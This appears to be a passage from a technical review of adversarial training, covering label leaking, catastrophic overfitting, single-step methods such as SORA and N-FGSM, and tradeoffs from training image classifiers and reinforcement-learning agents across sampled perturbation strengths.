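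Two observations support this explanation. The effect vanished when the attack did not use the true label, and also with multi-step attacks, whose disturbances are more varied. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise against measuring robustness with attacks that use the true label, and suggest using the label the network predicts instead.

Label leaking can be hard to notice. In an older classifier of handwritten digits, at most 79 of 10,000 test labels leaked, far fewer than the errors the attack caused. The leak was largest at ε = 0.3 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), so how much the perturbation revealed about the label depended on its size. This dependence could produce a peak in a robustness profile, though Kurakin and colleagues did not compare leaking across training magnitudes.

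### Making the attack weaker

A network can also lower its training loss by changing the attack, whose direction comes from the network's own gradient. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that training against such attacks has two very different ideal solutions. In one, the loss is low everywhere within ε of each image. In the other, it is low only at the point that the attack picks:

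L(single-step point) ≪ max L(x′) over all x′ within ε of x

The second solution has been called a degenerate minimum. The loss surface curves sharply near each image, so the gradient there points the attack in a poor direction.

Tramèr and colleagues looked for this in the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. The single-step attack achieved 19% of a multi-step attack's loss on an ordinary network and 7% on the adversarially trained one. The average similarity between the two attacks' directions, where 1 means identical, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient's average length was 0.17 in the trained network and 0.10 in the ordinary one, so the gradient had not vanished.

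The trained network misclassified 26.6% of images under a single-step attack calculated on itself, but 35% to 36% under attacks calculated on four other networks. Attacks calculated on the trained network were also weaker against an undefended Inception v4, causing a 31.1% error rate compared with 39.2% for attacks calculated on an ordinary Inception v3. Resistance to its own attack does not explain this difference, because that attack should then have remained effective against other networks.

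This network was trained on random magnitudes with an attack that did not use the true label, so neither a constant magnitude nor label leaking can explain its degenerate minimum. Sampling magnitudes can stop a network from relying on one perturbation length, but the network can still rely on the attack choosing a poor direction.

As one remedy, Tramèr and colleagues propose taking some of the training attacks from other, fixed networks, because the network being trained cannot weaken those attacks.

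### When small disturbances do more harm than large ones

The degenerate minimum can appear suddenly, within an epoch (one pass through the training images). In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, accuracy against multi-step attacks falls to almost zero while accuracy against the single-step training attack rises sharply. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) examined how attacks of intermediate size affect a model when this happens, in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*.

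In one experiment, a network was trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with fast adversarial training, which adds random noise to each image before an FGSM step, at a limit of 8/255 per pixel. The noise varies the change to individual pixels, but the largest change to any pixel is nearly always close to that limit. After its robustness collapsed, the network misclassified some images partway along the FGSM step, even though it classified them correctly when undisturbed and after the full step. This is called decision boundary distortion.

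They measured distortion by taking the images that the network classified correctly at both ends, checking 100 points in between, and calculating the share of these images misclassified at one or more of the points. Distortion appeared at epoch 22, when accuracy against multi-step attacks collapsed. It disappeared between epochs 45 and 72, when accuracy recovered, and then returned for good. Networks trained with multi-step attacks never had distortion.

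A drop in the multi-step attack's average disturbance also signaled the collapse, because the attack no longer needed its full budget to fool the network. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) reports the same drop with a different multi-step attack. The size of the disturbances from a two-step version revealed the collapse even though that version fooled the network only 16% of the time.

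Kim and colleagues' remedy keeps the direction of the single-step attack and chooses a new length for each image:

1. Calculate the usual single-step disturbance δ.
2. Test the network at equally spaced points along it, for instance δ/3, 2δ/3 and δ.
3. Train on the first point that the network misclassifies, or on the full step if it classifies them all correctly. If it already misclassifies the starting image, train on that.

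The table compares this remedy with fast adversarial training and multi-step training. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Accuracies are percentages of test images.

| Dataset and training | No attack | Single-step attack | 50-step attack | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fast adversarial training | 84.5 | 95.1 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10, three points checked | 87.7 | 50.5 | 33.9 | 3.9 |
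| CIFAR-10, seven-step attacks | 84.4 | 51.5 | 40.5 | 11.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, fast adversarial training | 26.2 | 49.0 | 0.0 | 19.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, three points checked | 49.6 | 12.5 | 7.8 | 25.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, two-step attacks | 46.3 | 14.7 | 10.3 | 27.7 |

On Tiny ImageNet, the collapsed network recognised nearly twice as many attacked images as clean ones. This is specialisation in the absolute sense, and the gap is far larger than the one-point dip in the earlier ImageNet results. Checking intermediate points prevented the collapse on both datasets and added relatively little training time, but multi-step training still protected better against the 50-step attack.

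Label leaking probably contributed to the 95.1% on CIFAR-10. When Kim and colleagues attacked only the images the network already classified correctly, its accuracy was 84.4%. The other 10.7 points must have come from images that it misclassified without an attack but classified correctly after an attack calculated from the true label.

### Is the constant magnitude the cause?

Kim and colleagues conclude that the fault in single-step training is "a fixed magnitude of the perturbation, not the direction of the attack". To support this, they recorded the average magnitude that their remedy used in each epoch and applied it to every image in ordinary fast adversarial training. The network still collapsed, so a suitable average was not enough and the choice of magnitude for each image mattered.

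However, their remedy searches for the magnitude at which the network currently fails and trains on that, so the experiment does not show whether magnitudes drawn at random for each image would have worked as well.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, give two reasons to doubt that constant magnitude is the whole cause. The first is the order of events. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with plain FGSM at 8/255, and after its collapse it was least accurate against perturbations about 20% as long as those used in training. When they retraced the collapse in small steps, accuracy against multi-step attacks fell to zero first. As it fell, single-step attacks at 20%, 60% and 100% of the training length all became less effective. Only later did the 20% attack become the most harmful of the three. The single-step attack direction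 therefore seems to have stopped being effective before the network became vulnerable to short perturbations.

This does not fully refute Kim and colleagues. Their measure counts an image as distorted if it fails at any of 100 points, so it could detect a narrow region of failure before average accuracy at 20% of the length starts to drop.

The second reason is that training with an attack of varying length also collapsed. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained with one step of DeepFool, an attack that estimates how far each image is from being misclassified and moves it just past that distance. At 8/255, accuracy against multi-step attacks began to fall around epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65. Throughout training, longer disturbances along the attack direction did more harm than shorter ones, so accuracy did not dip at weak strengths. Instead, the training attack's disturbances shrank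 until they were too small to be useful.

These results suggest that constant length determines the collapsed network's profile, but that the collapse can happen without it. In both cases the network made a one-step attack ineffective. With FGSM, which cannot shorten its step, this left the network vulnerable to some perturbations smaller than the training length.

The size of the constant magnitude also matters. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's CIFAR-10 experiments, plain FGSM training collapsed only above 5/255, and FGSM with a random start only above 8/255. Kos and Song trained their Pong agents at no more than 0.005, or about 1.3/255. This could explain why the agents showed no such failure, though a threshold for photographs may not apply to a game.

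Some images also seem to tolerate large steps better than others. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) grouped CIFAR-10 images by the length of their gradients and increased the step size. Training collapsed first on the images with long gradients. A single magnitude can therefore be safe for one image and too large for another.

Collapse also limits the benefit of following Sridhar and colleagues' recommendation to train above the expected attack strength. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) found that neither plain FGSM training nor the version with a random start benefited from a larger training radius, because both overfitted catastrophically. Its own single-step method avoided the collapse and could use a larger radius.

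### Explanations and remedies in 2025 and 2026

Recent work describes the problem as one of attacks that overshoot. Lin's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, links the collapse in robustness to "abnormal" adversarial examples, which conflict with the attack's aim of raising the loss, and reports that suppressing them can prevent the collapse. Lin traces the collapse to shortcuts in the network that resist the training attack without giving real robustness.

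Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, give the mathematics of overshooting. Let g be the gradient of the loss at an image, p the sign of each of its components, and H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. After a step of size α along p, the loss is approximately

L(x + αp) ≈ L(x) + α‖g‖₁ + ½α² pᵀHp

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g. If the last term is negative, the loss rises at first, peaks at α* = −‖g‖₁ / pᵀHp and then falls. By the same formula, a step longer than 2α* produces an image with a lower loss than the original. An attack with a fixed step then trains the network on easy examples and misses the harmful ones closer in.

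Teymourian and colleagues call the resulting pattern epsilon overfitting. They tested CIFAR-10 networks with single-step and multi-step attacks at five strengths. The table gives the percentages correct for a network trained with FGSM and one trained with their own method, SORA, both at 8/255:

| Training and test attack | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM training, single-step attack | 38.2 | 91.3 | 58.1 | 49.3 | 41.2 |
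| FGSM training, multi-step attack | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| SORA training, single-step attack | 69.4 | 64.0 | 51.8 | 40.4 | 32.9 |
| SORA training, multi-step attack | 69.0 | 62.7 | 44.0 | 28.5 | 14.2 |

Under single-step attacks, the FGSM network performed much worse at 3/255 than at 5/255. When Teymourian and colleagues trained with larger magnitudes, performance peaked at stronger attacks, which links the specialisation to the training magnitude. Under multi-step attacks, however, performance was close to zero at every strength. The network is not really safer at 5/255, because a multi-step attacker with that limit can still use the smaller perturbations that defeat it.

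SORA estimates the curvature during training and shortens the step when the loss bends sharply. It compares g with g′, the gradient at the attacked image, and calculates

α* = min(α_max, α₀ / (1 − pᵀg′/‖g‖₁))

where α₀ is a small constant and α_max is twice the perturbation budget. If the ratio pᵀg′/‖g‖₁ is 1 or more, the step is α_max. SORA averages the ratio over recent batches and uses the result for the next one, so it needs almost no extra computation. It then draws a separate step size for each pixel, uniformly between 0 and α*.

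Teymourian and colleagues also trained networks at four magnitudes and compared SORA with three other single-step methods. N-FGSM takes a constant step from a large random starting point and does not clip the result to the budget. MultiGrad changes only the pixels whose gradients agree across several random starts. ATAS, the method from the 2022 step-size paper, takes smaller steps for images with larger gradients. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then under ten-step attacks:

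| Method | Trained at 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 90.6 / 61.5 | 87.3 / 41.9 | 86.9 / 12.1 | 83.9 / 8.9 |
| MultiGrad | 87.6 / 66.5 | 80.6 / 43.3 | 73.5 / 36.7 | 74.9 / 0.0 |
| N-FGSM | 87.4 / 66.4 | 79.1 / 48.7 | 69.4 / 37.5 | 61.2 / 29.2 |
| SORA | 87.9 / 66.9 | 79.9 / 48.6 | 72.2 / 37.3 | 67.7 / 27.1 |

ATAS adapts its step size but does badly at the two largest magnitudes, while N-FGSM keeps its step size constant and avoids the collapse. SORA is about as robust as N-FGSM and more accurate on clean images, particularly at 16/255. The test magnitude is not stated, but the results are consistent with testing each network at the magnitude it was trained on. If so, they show which methods avoid collapse as training gets stronger, not how well robustness carries over to weaker attacks.

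On PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of bowel tissue, the differences were larger. Under AutoAttack, a demanding combination of attacks, SORA scored 35.5% and N-FGSM 1.9%. Teymourian and colleagues then removed parts of SORA to see which ones mattered:

| Version of SORA, on PathMNIST | No attack | Ten-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 84.7 | 45.6 |
| Without random step sizes | 85.7 | 45.4 |
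| With step sizes clamped | 86.8 | 34.1 |
| Without the curvature-based step size | 89.9 | 17.2 |

Random step sizes made almost no difference here, whereas the curvature-based size made a difference of 28 points. This fits poorly with the paper's general claim that varied disturbances are the key to avoiding epsilon overfitting. The result is also sensitive to settings, as raising α₀ from 0.02 to 0.05 cut accuracy under ten-step attacks from 45.6% to 19.9%. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, SORA used its maximum step size almost throughout training, so adaptation contributed little to its success there.

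The random part of SORA draws a different step for each pixel, and these differences average out over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. When α* is at its maximum, the ℓ2 length of the whole perturbation varies by only about 1% between draws, before clipping to valid pixel values. SORA varies the perturbation's shape much more than its length, so its results don't establish what would happen under sampled-magnitude training, where each image receives a single magnitude drawn from a wide range.

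### What carries over to agents

Kos and Song tested agents at strengths below their training strength, as did Schott and colleagues. Those tests measure whether performance falls, but not why. The experiments above on label leaking, the degenerate minimum and catastrophic overfitting all used image classifiers, so using these mechanisms to explain a result on HalfCheetah is an inference.

An agent could in principle learn to undo a gradient attack of constant length η₀. For a given policy, the attack turns each true observation x into one false observation, x + η₀A(x). If no two true observations lead to the same false one, the agent loses no information and could learn to correct for the disturbance. At a weaker test magnitude η, it would still correct for η₀ and overshoot by roughly η₀ − η. With no attack, it would behave as though its sensors were wrong by η₀ in the opposite direction.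 This correction would be difficult to learn, though, because the direction A changes whenever the policy does. An attack in a random direction would give the agent no predictable disturbance to undo.

The degenerate minimum has a closer counterpart. By the chain rule, the gradient in Schott and colleagues' critic-based attack is

g = J(x)ᵀ ∇ₐQ

where ∇ₐQ is the change in the critic's estimate for a small change in each torque, and J(x) describes how the policy's torques change with the observation. Training can alter J(x) so that the attack points in a less harmful direction. It cannot make the disturbance shorter, because the attack rescales it to length η. In this respect the attack resembles FGSM, which left regions of failure inside the training length, more than DeepFool, whose disturbances shrank.

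Unlike a classifier, an agent could also fail because its actions determine what it observes next. A robot trained under strong attacks may run slowly and get little practice at high speed. A weaker attack would let it run faster, leading to observations that were rare in its training. This explanation is also an inference, and it would apply even if the policy had learned nothing about the attack's direction.

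## Why is no single policy best at every strength?

If an attack always finds the worst disturbance within its budget, a policy cannot do better against a stronger attack than against a weaker one. It can still beat other policies at one strength and lose to them at another, because the best way to use an observation depends on how far the attacker can move it. A weak clue is worth using when the attacker can barely change it, but harmful when the attacker can reverse it. A policy that does not know the strength has to treat that clue the same way at every strength.

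### One strong feature and 25 weak ones

An invented classification problem shows the conflict exactly. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The classifier receives 26 features, each with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. One strong feature has mean y, and each of the 25 weak features has mean 0.3y. The attacker may shift every feature by up to ε. The classifier adds the strong feature to t times the sum of the weak ones and predicts the sign of the total.

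If t is not negative, the most harmful attack shifts every feature by the full ε against the label. The accuracy follows in three steps:

1. When y = +1, the total has an average of (1 − ε) + 25t(0.3 − ε). The case y = −1 is its mirror image.
2. The attack leaves the noise unchanged. The variances of the 26 terms add up to 1 + 25t², so the total has a standard deviation of √(1 + 25t²).
3. The classifier is right when the total has the same sign as the label, which happens with probability

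Φ( [(1 − ε) + 25t(0.3 − ε)] / √(1 + 25t²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The best weights come from the same formula in general form. If feature i has an average of μᵢy and a weight wᵢ ≥ 0, the fraction becomes

Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − ε) / √(Σ wᵢ²)

This is largest when the weights are proportional to μᵢ − ε. If μᵢ is smaller than ε, this rule would give a negative weight, but the attacker would then push the feature the other way, so the best weight is zero. The best weights are therefore proportional to max(μᵢ − ε, 0).

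*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) derives the same rule for the best linear classifier under ℓ∞ attacks. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) and *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) both give a linear rule as the best of all classifiers for two normally distributed classes like these, so a neural network could not do better at a known ε.

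The best t is 0.3 when there is no attack, 0.15/0.85 ≈ 0.18 at ε = 0.15, and zero from ε = 0.3 upwards. A classifier that faces the strengths 0, 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5 equally often has the highest average accuracy at t ≈ 0.027. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with the best in each column in bold:

| Rule trained at | t | ε = 0 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
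| 0 | 0.3 | **96.4** | 86.3 | 65.1 | 29.0 | 69.2 |
| 0.15 | 0.18 | 95.9 | **87.2** | 70.0 | 38.7 | 73.0 |
| 0.3 or above | 0 | 84.1 | 80.2 | **75.8** | **69.1** | 77.3 |
| All four strengths | 0.027 | 88.4 | 82.7 | 75.6 | 64.1 | **77.7** |

The best rule changes with the perturbation strength. The rule trained on all four strengths is not the best at any of them, but it has the highest average, only 0.4 points above the rule that ignores the weak features.

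Training at ε = 0.15 lowers accuracy without an attack by only half a point, while training at ε = 0.3 lowers it by 12 points. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove that, for small ε, this loss grows at most in proportion to ε². In this example, their bound allows a loss of 0.8 points at ε = 0.15.

### When the conflict disappears

The conflict depends on the features being unequal. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues show that, with independent features and equally common classes, one classifier is best both with and without an ℓ∞ attack only if the averages of all informative features have the same size, which must be at least ε. For example, if all 26 features had an average of 0.3y, the best rule would weight them equally at every strength below 0.3. The researchers call such symmetry "unimaginable" in practice.

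It also depends on the norm. An ℓ2 attack of length ε lowers the total by ε times the length of the weight vector, so the accuracy in the example becomes

Φ( Σ wᵢμᵢ / √(Σ wᵢ²) − ε )

When the attack is measured in the ℓ2 norm, it subtracts the same amount whatever the weights are, so the rule trained at zero is best at every strength. Dobriban and colleagues prove that this rule is the best of all possible classifiers when the classes are equally common. The 2026 HalfCheetah study measured its attacks in the ℓ2 norm, so the table above doesn't necessarily apply to them.

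Under ℓ2 attacks, the conflict returns when the features have unequal noise. If feature i has standard deviation σᵢ, the denominator becomes √(Σ σᵢ²wᵢ²), so the amount subtracted depends on the weights, and the best weights generally change with ε. HalfCheetah's observations have mixed units, so they probably resemble this case more than the equal-noise one.

Dobriban and colleagues find that standard and robust accuracy conflict in another ℓ2 case, when one class is more common than the other. They stress that more data, more computation, a different training method or a different type of classifier would not remove the conflict, because no classifier is best at both.

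### Robust features and weakly predictive ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known version of this argument. In its model, one feature equals the label with probability p, say 95%, and otherwise equals its opposite. There are also a large number d of weak features, each with a mean of m times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Each weak feature is only slightly correlated with the label, but with m = 3/√d their average predicts it correctly more than 99% of the time. A classifier therefore has to use the weak features to exceed 95% accuracy.

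An attacker with ε = 2m can shift the average of every weak feature from m to −m, exactly what it would be under the opposite label. Suppose a classifier errs on a share e₁ of undisturbed inputs whose strong feature is right, and on a share e₂ of those whose strong feature is wrong. Its overall error is

δ = p·e₁ + (1 − p)·e₂

An attacked input with a right strong feature looks just like an undisturbed input of the other class with a wrong strong feature. The classifier gets it right only when it would have erred on that other input, which happens a share e₂ of the time. In the same way, it gets attacked inputs with a wrong strong feature right a share e₁ of the time. Its accuracy under the worst attack is therefore at most

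p·e₂ + (1 − p)·e₁ ≤ δ·p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on undisturbed inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, for linear classifiers in this model, ordinary training gives more than 99% accuracy without an attack and less than 1% with one, while adversarial training gives accuracy p in both cases, against any ε below 1. The proof assumes that the weak features are slightly more informative (m of at least 4/√d) and that p is at most 0.975.

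A test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, showed a similar pattern. The ordinary linear classifier used even weakly correlated pixels, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. Adding more weakly correlated pixels to an ordinary classifier's input raised its accuracy but lowered its robustness.

Real training does not always follow this pattern, because networks rarely reach the best possible rule. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised accuracy on undisturbed images when they trained on few images, most clearly on MNIST, but lowered it when they used the full training sets. Something similar may explain why Oikarinen and colleagues' robust Hopper and Walker2d agents beat the ordinary agents even with no attack. If the ordinary agents were far from their best, adversarial training could have improved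 performance in ways unrelated to attacks, although no one has tested this on those agents.

### An average is not a worst case

Because sampled-magnitude training maximises an average, the rule trained on all four strengths in the table loses five points at ε = 0.5 but gains about four at ε = 0 and two and a half at ε = 0.15. This tradeoff is good if the four strengths are equally common, but poor if the designer expects an attacker to choose the strength, since the attacker would choose 0.5.

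If the attack used in training always finds the worst disturbance within its budget, the worst strength in any range is the largest one, so preparing for it doesn't require sampling. Training at a constant budget of 0.5 prepares for the worst case between 0 and 0.5. It produces the rule that ignores the weak features, which is at least 69.1% accurate throughout the range, compared with 64.1% for the sampled rule.

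In *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) argue that preparing for the worst case can be overly cautious, because real attackers often have to get past protected sensors and may not find the best attack. They propose judging an agent by its regret, the difference between its return and that of the best policy for the attacks it faces. This gives a third way to rank the rules in the table, by their largest shortfall at any of the four strengths. That shortfall is about 40 points for the rule trained at 0, 30 for the one trained at 0.15, 12 for the one trained at 0.3 or above, and 8 for the sampled rule.

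The sampled rule was not trained to minimise its largest shortfall, which a slightly higher weight of t ≈ 0.037 would reduce to about 7 points. However, people who call an agent broadly robust usually mean something close to low regret across a range of perturbation strengths, and sampling is better suited to that aim than to the worst case.

The 2026 HalfCheetah results partly fit this pattern. Besides agents with constant and uniformly sampled magnitudes, Schott and colleagues trained one with an adaptive magnitude, which the program sets according to the agent's current state. Agents tailored to one strength slightly outperformed it at some strengths but did worse than it with no attack or under stronger attacks.

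The uniformly sampled agents fit this explanation less well, because the adaptive agent beat them at every strength tested, including zero. If a policy has the highest possible average over a range of strengths, no rival can beat it throughout that range, because the rival would then have a higher average. Unless the sampled agents did better at untested strengths, their training did not find the best compromise available, and part of their deficit must have come from difficulties in learning.

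### Errors that build up over an episode

An agent's mistakes also carry over into later steps. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, bound the resulting loss:

J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ 2R_max·D / (1 − γ)²

The left-hand side is the return lost to the worst attack within the budget. On the right, R_max is the largest possible reward in one step, and D is the total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities with and without the attack, averaged over the states the undisturbed policy visits. This distance is 0 if the attack doesn't change the probabilities and 1 if the two sets of actions never overlap. The discount factor γ weights a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ.

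The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears once because the attack can change the action at every step, and again because each change can affect all the rewards that follow. With γ = 0.99, the value Schott and colleagues used, each factor is 100 and their product is 10,000.

The bound is very loose. Two returns can never differ by more than 2R_max/(1 − γ), so the bound improves on that limit only if D is below 1 − γ, which is 1% here. It shows how losses can build up, but it can't be used to predict how much HalfCheetah will lose at a given magnitude.

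Many training methods for agents add λ times a robustness penalty to the ordinary loss. Andam and colleagues show that this amounts to maximising the undisturbed return while requiring a minimum return under attack, with λ as the Lagrange multiplier for that requirement. A constant λ fixes the compromise between undisturbed return and robustness before training starts. Their method raises λ when the policy is not robust enough and lowers it otherwise, which makes the compromise easier to choose but does not remove it.

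### Cautious routes and lost rewards

An agent can also respond to attacks by taking a different route. Schott and colleagues give the example of a narrow bridge, where a false observation can make the agent fall. If a detour is almost as good, a robust agent should avoid the bridge.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that crossing the bridge gives a return of 100 − 400η and the detour gives 80 − 50η:

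| Route | η = 0 | η = 0.05 | η = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Detour | 80 | 77.5 | 72.5 |

Taking the bridge is better below a perturbation strength of η ≈ 0.057, and taking the detour is better above it. An agent trained at a constant strength of 0.15 learns the detour, so it scores 20 points less than it would by taking the bridge when there is no attack.

Sampling does not necessarily help. If η is uniform between 0 and 0.3, its average is 0.15. Both returns fall linearly with η, so the detour again has the higher average return, 72.5 against 40 for the bridge, and the agent learns the same route as under constant-magnitude training. With a range from 0 to 0.1, it would learn to cross the bridge.

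Schott and colleagues derive a general condition for such a change of route. Their method weights value without an attack by α and value under the worst attack by 1 − α. Apart from a correction term, the agent prefers the safer action when the value gained by taking it under the worst attack is more than α/(1 − α) times the value lost by taking it without an attack. In the bridge example, if the worst attack has magnitude 0.15, the detour gains 32.5 under that attack and loses 20 without one. The agent takes the detour at α = 0.6, where the gain must exceed 30, and crosses the bridge at α = 0.7, where the gain must exceed about 47.

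If there is no detour, strong attacks interfere with learning instead. An agent that falls off the bridge in every training episode never receives the reward on the other side. It may also stay in a poor region because it never finds the way out. In a small grid world where the attack altered the agent's movements rather than its observations, Schott and colleagues found that planning for the worst case made the agent avoid the path to the goal altogether.

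This is worse than a compromise between strengths, because an agent that never reaches the far side during training can't learn to cross even under weak attacks, although a policy that does so exists. Sampling has an advantage that the average alone does not capture, since episodes with weak attacks can teach the agent how to reach the reward, and that experience may help it under stronger attacks.

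### Telling the policy how strong the attack is

Much of the conflict disappears if the policy can depend on the attack strength. In the example with 26 features, a classifier given ε could use the best weights for each strength and would score 96.4%, 87.2%, 75.8% and 69.1%. The average would be 82.1%, which is 4.4 points above the sampled rule. Accuracy would still be lower under stronger attacks, because they destroy information that no rule can recover.

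Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, built image classifiers with a similar control. Their networks receive λ, the weight given to robustness in the training loss, as an extra input. For each training image, the program draws λ from six values between 0 and 1 and uses it both as the input and in the loss. Small additional networks use λ to scale and shift the signals inside the classifier. A user can later change λ without retraining.

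On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, one such network had 94.43% accuracy without an attack and 62.16% with one at one end of its range. At the other end, it had 97.07% and 37.32%. Its results were close to those of networks trained separately for each λ, and sometimes better. It also worked at values of λ it had not been trained on.

The extra input was not enough by itself. Batch normalisation, a component that rescales a network's internal signals using their averages and spread, behaved very differently for clean and attacked images. When the network used the same component for both, changing λ from 1 to 0.1 hardly changed accuracy under attack, which stayed between 61.81% and 62.62%, while accuracy without an attack stayed below 94%. Wang and colleagues solved this by giving the network one copy of the component for λ = 0 and another for all other values.

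These results show that one network can offer several compromises, but not that it can adapt to the strength of an attack. The magnitude was 8/255 throughout training, and λ represented the user's priorities, not the attacker's strength. The user also has to know when to change λ. Wang and colleagues measured about 1.7% more arithmetic on one network, using a version that could also run at reduced width. *Sparse Mixture Once-for-all Adversarial Training for Efficient In-Situ Trade-Off* (2023) argues that such designs also need more storage and often respond more slowly.

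### Working out the strength from experience

An agent rarely knows the attack's strength, but it may be able to infer from its returns which policies work. Liu and colleagues train a small set of policies in advance and choose among them during use. At the start of each episode, the program picks a policy at random according to a set of weights. It then increases the weights of policies that have brought high returns, so it doesn't need to identify the attack.

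They train the set by repeatedly adding policies that no random mixture of the existing ones can match against every attacker. The sampled rule in the earlier table would qualify. A random mixture of the rules trained at 0.15 and at 0.3 or above can match its 88.4% accuracy at ε = 0, but that mixture scores only about 58% at ε = 0.5, where the sampled rule scores 64.1%.

For k policies, T episodes and H steps per episode, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, the average regret relative to the best policy in the set is at most

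2H·√(k·ln k / T)

With five policies, this guarantees regret below 10% of the maximum return only after about 3,200 episodes, though learning may be faster in practice. Liu and colleagues report higher returns than earlier methods on simulated robots, with and without attacks.

They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee vanishing regret relative to all possible policies, even when the attacker can only choose between the true state and one false one. Their proof relies on swapping states with very different consequences, so it may not apply to small disturbances to a robot's sensors.

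A policy with memory might adapt to the attack strength within an episode. In the 26-feature example, one observation gives little information about ε, but the strong and weak features tend to agree when there is no attack and disagree at ε = 0.5. If the strength stays constant, a few dozen observations are usually enough to tell these two cases apart, and a HalfCheetah episode has 1,000. Adapting would be much less useful against an attacker that changes its strength once the policy has adapted.

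The evidence from agents is less specific. The 2024 survey by Schott and colleagues cites two studies in which recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, were more resilient because they did not depend on a single observation. Such networks can also detect changes in how the environment behaves. The survey does not report whether the networks learned to recognise an attack's strength.

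Making the network larger is less promising. The survey cites work in which larger networks could be less robust and reducing the capacity of the deeper layers helped. Extra capacity could let a policy store a different response for each perturbation strength, but the policy would need some information about the strength to choose between them.

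## How should training strengths be drawn and ordered?

In sampled-magnitude training, the designer must choose the maximum attack strength, how often each strength is used, how many inputs to leave unperturbed, how often to draw a new strength, and whether to present the strengths in a planned order. Experiments have tested the effect of order most directly. Studies that differ in the other choices usually differ in many other ways too, so the arguments for those choices rely partly on calculation.

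### The upper limit

If the maximum strength is too high, the attack leaves nothing to learn from. On MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, an attack that can change each pixel by 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, also give the limit for ℓ2 attacks on two equally common, normally distributed classes with equal noise. The lowest possible error rate under an attack of length ε is

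Φ( (2ε − D) / 2σ )

where D is the distance between the averages of the two classes and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The error rate reaches one half, the same as guessing, when ε = D/2. In the earlier problem with 26 features, D is about 3.6, so training against ℓ2 attacks longer than about 1.8 would be pointless.

Real datasets have no such formula, and accuracy under the training attack can hide the problem. Shaeiri and colleagues trained a digit classifier at 0.5, where robustness is impossible, and it classified 80% of attacked digits correctly under the training attack. An attack with more, smaller steps cut this to 30%, and one that followed the gradient itself instead of its sign cut it to between 14% and 20%. The same attacks made little difference to a network trained at 0.4. A designer who raises the upper limit therefore needs a stronger attack for testing than for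 training.

Shaeiri and colleagues also describe a way to find the limit during training. They raise ε by 0.01 each epoch and stop when the training loss suddenly jumps.

### The shape of the distribution

Two distributions with the same range can give very different amounts of practice at each strength. Schott and colleagues drew strengths uniformly. Kurakin and colleagues used a half-normal distribution, which is the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero. Theirs had a standard deviation of 8 grey levels before they cut it off at 16. The table compares it with a uniform distribution over the same range:

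| Strength in grey levels | Uniform, 0 to 16 | Half-normal, cut at 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 25% | 40.1% |
| 4 to 8 | 25% | 31.4% |
| 8 to 12 | 25% | 19.2% |
| 12 to 16 | 25% | 9.2% |
| Mean strength | 8 | 5.8 |

About 72% of the half-normal draws are below 8, compared with half of the uniform ones. Attacks above 12 are less than two-fifths as common as under uniform sampling. Kurakin and colleagues write that the half-normal distribution gave their best results, but they published no accuracies for any other distribution.

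The 26-feature problem shows how much the shape can matter. Suppose that training strengths run from 0 to 0.5, and that the half-normal distribution again has a standard deviation of half the maximum. The table gives the rule with the highest average accuracy under each distribution, where t is the weight on the weak features, and its accuracy at four test strengths in per cent:

| Training distribution | Best t | ε = 0 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
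|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.03 | 89 | 83 | 76 | 63 |
| Half-normal | 0.10 | 94 | 86 | 73 | 50 |

The half-normal rule gains five points with no attack and loses 13 at the maximum strength, where it does no better than guessing. Both rules fit the description "sampled magnitudes between 0 and 0.5", so that description alone is little help in predicting how a policy will perform at either end of the range.

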